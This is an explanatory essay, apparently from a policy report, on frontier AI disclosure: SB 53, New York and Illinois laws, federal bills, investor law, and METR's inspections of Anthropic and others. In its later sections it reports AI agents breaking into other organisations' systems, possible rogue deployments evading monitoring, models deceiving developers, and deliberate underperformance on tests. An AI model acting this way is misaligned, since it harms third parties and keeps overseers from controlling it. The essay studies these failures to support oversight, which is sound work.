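Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known argument that good practice can benefit a company commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he thinks a company can also start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible, with market forces then pushing its rivals to adopt them.

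*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how competition for staff can encourage responsible practices. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public risk analyses help society oversee the industry.

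Askell and colleagues raised the problem that customers can't judge a complex model's safety. The recruiting argument avoids this problem because AI researchers are much better judges, and companies badly want to hire them. Recruits can only choose a company for its practices if they know about them, so companies have a reason to publicise them.

The race to the top should work better for cheap practices, such as publishing tests that a company already runs, than for expensive ones. If a company loses $2 million for each researcher who goes to a rival, copying a safety practice that costs $10 million a year saves money once more than five researchers a year would otherwise turn the company down for lack of it. A practice that costs $100 million, such as a long delay to a release, would have to prevent more than 50 such losses.

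Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he doesn't name the practices or count the recruits. A rival has publicly copied Anthropic at least once. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But recruiting may have had little to do with it, because both companies were under scrutiny over agents that had hacked other systems.

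The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Amodei's second essay in December 2026. He mostly likes the recruiting effect, but suspects that some candidates cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. His main objection concerns the race to build more capable models. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safeguards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals that copy Anthropic end up with inadequate safeguards on models that arrive sooner. Disclosure has a similar limit, since companies that match the best published report can still leave out whatever it leaves out.

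Mowshowitz also thinks the promise about evaluators has partly failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access, but not the full access an employee has, because they need to protect their intellectual property. A rival can therefore copy a commitment to openness and still be limited by the same need to protect trade secrets.

Amodei himself doesn't want to rely on the race to the top alone. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei's second essay proposes legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development.

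### Objections to disclosure laws

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, the bill that became California's frontier AI law. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a July 2025 hearing, records these positions and summarises the wider case against AI safety rules as a worry that the evidence is too limited and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. Opponents of disclosure laws elsewhere have also objected on free-speech grounds.

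Paperwork is a bigger burden for smaller companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If the lawyers and technical staff who prepare the reports cost $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company that brings in $100 million, but only 0.1% for one that brings in $5 billion. To address this, the committee proposed that the bill exempt developers with annual revenue below $100 million. An exemption like this protects start-ups, but not mid-sized companies whose revenue has just passed the limit.

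Rules can also go out of date. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, he wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The July 2025 version of SB 53 applied to developers that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of that computation, the model would fall below a fixed threshold. The bill let the state's attorney general update the definition. Instead of setting a particular safety standard, which would go out of date sooner, it required developers to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks.

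Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53, which he describes as written for the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he describes as "for real". If other companies do the same, a law may produce more documents without outsiders learning much more.

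Companies that operate nationally also complain about having to follow different state laws. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists some of the differences. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, a year after California's, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal reporting of risks and protection for whistleblowers. These duties mostly add to one another, so a developer can meet them all at some expense. They would conflict if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret, but Tam lists no such case.

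Companies that want a single set of rules do not necessarily oppose regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI, which had by then changed its position on SB 53, argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about frontier AI should go through democratic processes. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls the proposal "reverse federalism" because it would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

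The objection that a law will force companies to give away trade secrets is weaker than the others, at least in California. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let developers redact what they needed to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They had to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Outsiders may still find it hard to tell whether a redaction protects a secret or the company's reputation. Anthropic's redactions of a METR report later raised this question.

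### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that companies that ask for safety rules want to hold back their competitors. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry or company bending regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for some of Anthropic's competitors. After years of reporting on companies, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

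A rule can favour a company even if its founders sincerely believe in it. Anthropic already publishes long system cards and risk reports, so a law requiring them would cost it little, while a rival that publishes less would have to hire people and answer awkward questions. The charge is plausible to that extent.

It explains SB 53 less well. The thresholds for computation and revenue were meant to spare small companies, so most of the burden would fall on large developers that can easily afford it. Several business groups opposed the bill, though they would have had a reason to support it if they had expected it to shield established companies from newcomers. Amodei's 2026 proposals also include speed limits on self-improving AI, which would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

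### What the federal government offers instead

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies to the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government didn't publish the rules and that smaller AI labs were unhappy. Outsiders can suspect regulatory capture in unpublished rules just as they can in a law that large companies helped to write, but they have less chance to check for it.

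The administration published its next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems get fixed.

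Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. For now, they have no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

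The accord does even less for disclosure than for safety. The auditors' findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers of control requires a company to publish anything. The dangers it names are all catastrophic or related to cybersecurity, so a company could comply fully without testing how its chatbot answers a suicidal teenager.

The accord still adds an outside audit for any signatory that didn't already have one, and a board committee that receives bad news in writing will find it harder to claim ignorance. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump's leadership. Amodei also signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

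## The case for disclosure required by law

Supporters of disclosure laws think voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord give the public and governments too little information. They want an early law that makes developers produce evidence about the dangers of their models, so that lawmakers know more when they later decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

### "Trust but verify"

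The best-known version of this argument comes from California. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025. They didn't endorse any particular bill, but described an approach they called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state relies on the companies' technical expertise and requires them to disclose what they know about risks, while someone independent checks what they say.

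Detailed rules can soon go out of date, but if a government waits for proof of harm, some of the harm may be irreversible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Companies hold much of the expertise and evidence that governments lack, since they run the tests and usually see the failures first. A law can require them to share it without dictating how they build their models.

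A made-up example shows what such evidence could be worth. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A dangerous model would do $30 billion of damage, which a strict safety rule costing $10 billion would prevent. Without more evidence, the expected damage is $9 billion, less than the cost of the rule, so the government accepts the risk. Now suppose a disclosure law costing $100 million would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The government would then impose the rule only if it is, at an expected cost of $3 billion. Including the cost of the disclosure law, the expected total falls from $9 billion to $3.1 billion.

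If companies hide half of the dangerous cases, the total is $6.1 billion. The disclosure law still pays for itself but loses about half of its benefit, so someone needs to verify what companies disclose. The calculation also assumes that the government acts on bad news, because otherwise the law costs $100 million and prevents nothing.

Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to consider evidence beyond the harms that have already happened, including simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, such as energy and consumer products. They also argue for starting early, because the first choices about a technology tend to persist, as they did with the internet. But that is also a reason to design reporting rules carefully, since a bad one could last just as long.

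A law can also solve the collective action problem between developers. In the example of two developers with alarming test results, silence was worth 1 more than publishing. If the state fines silent developers, and the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than 1, both do better by publishing, and neither has to trust the other.

Some people who don't want heavy regulation also support these laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey reviews the laws of California, New York and Illinois for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi and colleagues also treat California's law as a first step. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information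 about serious incidents.

Some of the people behind these proposals have since moved to organisations that the law affects. Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write Carnegie's, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, who also helped write it, is at the California office that receives companies' reports. According to Carnegie, all three finished their work on its report before they moved. The moves don't make the argument wrong, though people who worry about regulatory capture will notice them.

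### What California's law requires

SB 53 became law in September 2025. In its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but says that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

A company's duties depend on its revenue and how much computation it uses to train a model. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This revenue threshold is five times the one the Assembly committee had proposed in July 2025.

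| Disclosure | Who must make it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Yearly review; changes published, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as languages and intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public | By release |
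| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days after discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |

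The law turns some voluntary promises into binding ones. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. But the developer decides how strict its rules on each subject are, so it has a reason to promise less than it would in a voluntary document.

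Little of this is about how a model works. The report a developer publishes at release, which can be part of a system card, doesn't have to mention the training data, the model's size or the amount of computation, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a model is above the legal threshold.

The law also leaves out most harm to individual users. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides through separate conversations, the deaths wouldn't meet this definition, though California has a separate law on companion chatbots.

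The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under this wording, a developer doesn't have to report a model that breaks into another company's systems and does modest damage without deceiving the developer.

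The public won't see the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must write an annual summary of anonymised, combined information for the legislature and the governor. The state may therefore learn about a pattern of failures without customers learning whose models failed.

Employees can give the state information that their company leaves out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their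 dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem during other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

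The law is a weak financial deterrent. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face none for ignoring their duties under the law. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, one maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. If such a company expected to lose $20 million in sales by publishing a bad result, it would save money by withholding the result and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Repeated violations would cost more, though, and a company may fear the scandal more than the fine.

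### Which models are big enough

Suppose a company with revenue of $800 million has trained one model, using 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and has no plans for a larger one. The model is below the threshold, so the company isn't a frontier developer and none of the duties in the table apply to it, regardless of its revenue.

The law adds the operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes to those used in the original training run. If the company uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and it becomes a large frontier developer. If it uses only 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and it still has no duties. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations.

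Now suppose the company already has an older model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company is then a large frontier developer and needs a framework. But it doesn't have to publish a report when it releases the smaller model, or tell the state about an incident involving that model, because those duties apply only to models above the threshold. The whistleblower rules, however, cover catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size, so a safety employee who warned about the smaller model would be protected.

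The wording is less clear about several versions of one model. A company could start with the model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations and make two versions of it, using another 3 × 10²⁵ on each. The total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but only 9 × 10²⁵ would have gone into each version. The definition appears to count each model separately, which would put both versions below the threshold.

Leading companies do release models of this size. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out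 that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have taken more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

If only Anthropic's largest models exceeded SB 53's compute threshold, the company is still a large frontier developer, but the law wouldn't require it to publish risk assessments for most of its 2026 models, including some that were among the most capable in the world at release. Any system cards for those models would be voluntary.

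Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold based only on computation can miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said this had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* mentions that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over attacks on Hugging Face. An attack like that might also have fallen outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model.

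Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently, although he can't see their figures. He acknowledged that revealing the amount of computation put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep it secret. The disclosure is some evidence that companies don't always protect such information. It also advertised Anthropic's efficiency 15 days after the company's shares began trading.

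A lower threshold would also go out of date. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, the gains would cancel out the tenfold cut in about two years.

The legislature could instead use pre-training loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies slow down together at agreed levels of loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, though "labs rarely share this kind of data". But he pointed out that pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have applied to the weaker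 model first. A disclosure requirement based on loss would have the same flaw, though Pachocki wasn't proposing one.

Testing what a model can do would be more direct, but a company might not know until after training whether the law applied, and it could dispute the results or make the model do badly on purpose. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition. Changes are slower under the final version because the legislature has to pass them. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027.

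The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold based on computation is simple and lets developers know in advance whether they are covered, but outsiders can't verify a number that companies keep secret. One fix would be to attach the duties to the company, so that a developer with one model above the threshold has to report on all its widely used models. The whistleblower rules already work in much the same way.

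### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and several bills in Congress would go further. Tam says the federal proposals combine audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for New York, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) for the federal proposals.

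| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What companies disclose | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Frameworks, release reports, incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit; fines up to $1 million per violation; protection for safety staff |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Frameworks, incidents within 72 hours; applies above $500 million in revenue | Registration with the state; fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
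| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Much the same as in California | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Evidence for federal evaluations | A regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Evidence for federal evaluations | Approval needed before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Access for government evaluators inside the company | Liability for a model's unintended harm to third parties; possible limits on the pace of development |

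New York will give companies three days to report an incident after discovering it, compared with 15 in California, so they will probably have to report before they have worked out what went wrong. Earlier reports will contain more mistakes, but they will also leave less time for the same failure to happen elsewhere. Audits matter more than deadlines to the "verify" part of the argument. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to say how much outside evaluators were involved, and a company can answer that they weren't. Illinois will require an independent audit every year.

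All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They would also change the penalty for disclosing too little. A company that does so risks a fine under a disclosure law, but under the MONITOR Act it could be refused permission to release its model. A regulator that refuses permission unless it sees good evidence would behave like the sceptical buyers in the theory of unraveling. But it would have to be able to tell good evidence from bad. The rules would also take time to come into force, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start until 18 months after it passed.

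California may move sooner. In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers. The main change, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), is that the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. Newsom had recently signed two laws that prepare for this, one on independent verification organisations and the other creating a register of AI auditors.

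The experts also want to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of these proposals is law. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override the state's rules and that they are more likely to be defeated in court.

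### Disclosing how much AI builds AI

The Californian experts would also require developers to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development. Companies increasingly use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. If models eventually do nearly all of this work, a process known as recursive self-improvement, progress could become much faster and people could lose track of what is changing. The experts want the state to have the power to cap this use of AI, and it would need these disclosures before it could enforce a cap.

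A report published at release comes too late for this purpose, because a model can do months of research inside a company before any customer uses it. SB 53 deals with internal use mainly through the framework and the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that federal law require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also wants companies to report serious incidents publicly.

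Anthropic has already published some figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself does, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August 2026, Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work and contributed to more than 90%.

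More than 30,000 research and engineering agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Its monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 of the agents' decisions. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss decisions they should block, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone. In one week in July, 6% of the computation for AI research and development went to safety work.

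Outsiders can learn things from these numbers that they would not find in any system card, and rivals could copy little from an aggregate such as 26%. But Anthropic chose what to measure and decided what counts as leading a project or as safety research. Another company could use looser definitions and report 15% for safety while doing the same work. It could also choose a week when it was running a large safety experiment. A law could set common definitions and reporting periods so that people could compare companies and see trends. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit are also meant to monitor such figures.

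### What investors learn

Securities law already requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose a good deal. Anthropic joined them on November 19, 2026, when it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. In the United States, a company must publish a prospectus before such a sale, describing its business, finances and main investment risks. After listing, it must file regular reports and promptly announce certain important events. For example, a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gives companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material.

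In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether an event that might happen is material depends on both its probability and its expected size relative to the company as a whole.

Investor law has two advantages over SB 53. Shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, and their losses can run to billions of dollars, which should worry a company much more than SB 53's fine of $1 million. Investor law also applies regardless of how much computation was used to train a model. If a dangerous flaw threatens a company's main product, the company may have to tell investors even if training took far fewer operations than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶.

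But the prospectus describes dangers to the investment, which can be much smaller than the dangers to everyone else. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage to the public is $500 million a year. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $100 million a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. They might reasonably care more about losing a large customer. SB 53 puts dangers to the public first, and excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage.

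The same gap affects what companies disclose about protecting users. A test showing that a chatbot often mishandles conversations about suicide matters to a parent straight away. It becomes material to investors if it is likely to lead to expensive lawsuits, new regulation or lost sales. Even then, the company can warn in general terms that its products may harm users and that it may be liable, without publishing the test.

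Investor law also doesn't generally forbid silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over a false statement or a half-truth. The rules for a prospectus are stricter, because a company is also liable for leaving out material facts that the law requires it to include. Between share sales, though, a listed developer is much like the salesman in Milgrom's model, who can't lie but can choose what to leave out.

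Investors and the public sometimes need to know about the same event for different reasons. Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Investors would want to know how much later the model will go on sale and what the delay will cost, while people worried about its safety would want to know which safeguards weren't good enough and how Anthropic will decide in January whether they have improved.

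## The case that published reports need inspection from inside

In January, people outside Anthropic will have little chance to judge for themselves whether its safeguards have improved. Critics of self-reporting think outsiders have the same problem with most of what developers publish about safety. A company can be honest and still run weak tests, misread the results or overlook a failure, and readers who see only the finished document can't tell. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute grade companies, but they also work from outside. The critics therefore want outside inspectors to go into the company and compare its account with the underlying records.

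### What an inspector might find

Anthropic's search for its own incidents supports the critics, because its first public account missed a case that staff later found while preparing for an outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) from cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across these in August while assembling material to share with the research group METR, and found a fourth case in them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

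Inspectors also find problems themselves. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, people from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* list new vulnerabilities found in both exercises.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that checking companies' claims is not enough, and that most of what companies say about losing control of AI is too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses, gather new evidence and publish it so that others can judge. In 2026, METR did some work checking companies' claims and some gathering its own evidence.

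### Anthropic's February risk report

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument using private material from Anthropic and noted that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, such as Anthropic's internal tests of research ability.

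In May, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey's questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. The survey was also small. If 14% of a company's researchers thought a model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had considered only full automation, although a model could create similar dangers by greatly speeding up research that people still lead.

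METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it could. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it, and the same kind of argument could give the wrong answer about a stronger model.

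The review also led to a revised argument, which METR assessed. METR expected Anthropic to publish similar revisions. The same thing had happened in March, when METR (2026) used an unredacted copy to review a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work.

### Four companies in one assessment

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and published research to judge whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

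METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the deployments to become substantially more robust within months. A system card would be a poor basis for this conclusion, because METR was looking at how whole companies used models that might never be released to the public.

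The companies couldn't block the report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant. A company could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.

Letting companies leave a pilot quietly could make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave quietly, readers will see serious problems at one company in eight, when the true figure is three in ten.

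METR said it accepted such terms because it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this dependence affected both the design of the pilot and METR's later decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though customers or regulators might have found them useful.

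### The claim that misalignment risk was low

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also included a review of the argument, written by its own model, Claude.

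METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument in October. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor changes to the text but did not change its conclusions.

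Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If limited ability is what keeps the current models safe, Anthropic will need a different argument for more capable ones. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

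METR's review from inside was light, but it also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's most ambitious work at Anthropic was a study of whether AI was speeding up AI development. The study ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, but refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for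 nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

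METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combines this measure with the interviews and other internal evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

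Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Both figures can be right. Suppose a project takes 60 days of coding and 40 days of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the coding takes 5 days and the project takes 45 days instead of 100, so the company finishes it about 2.2 times as fast.

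### The public and private versions of the August report

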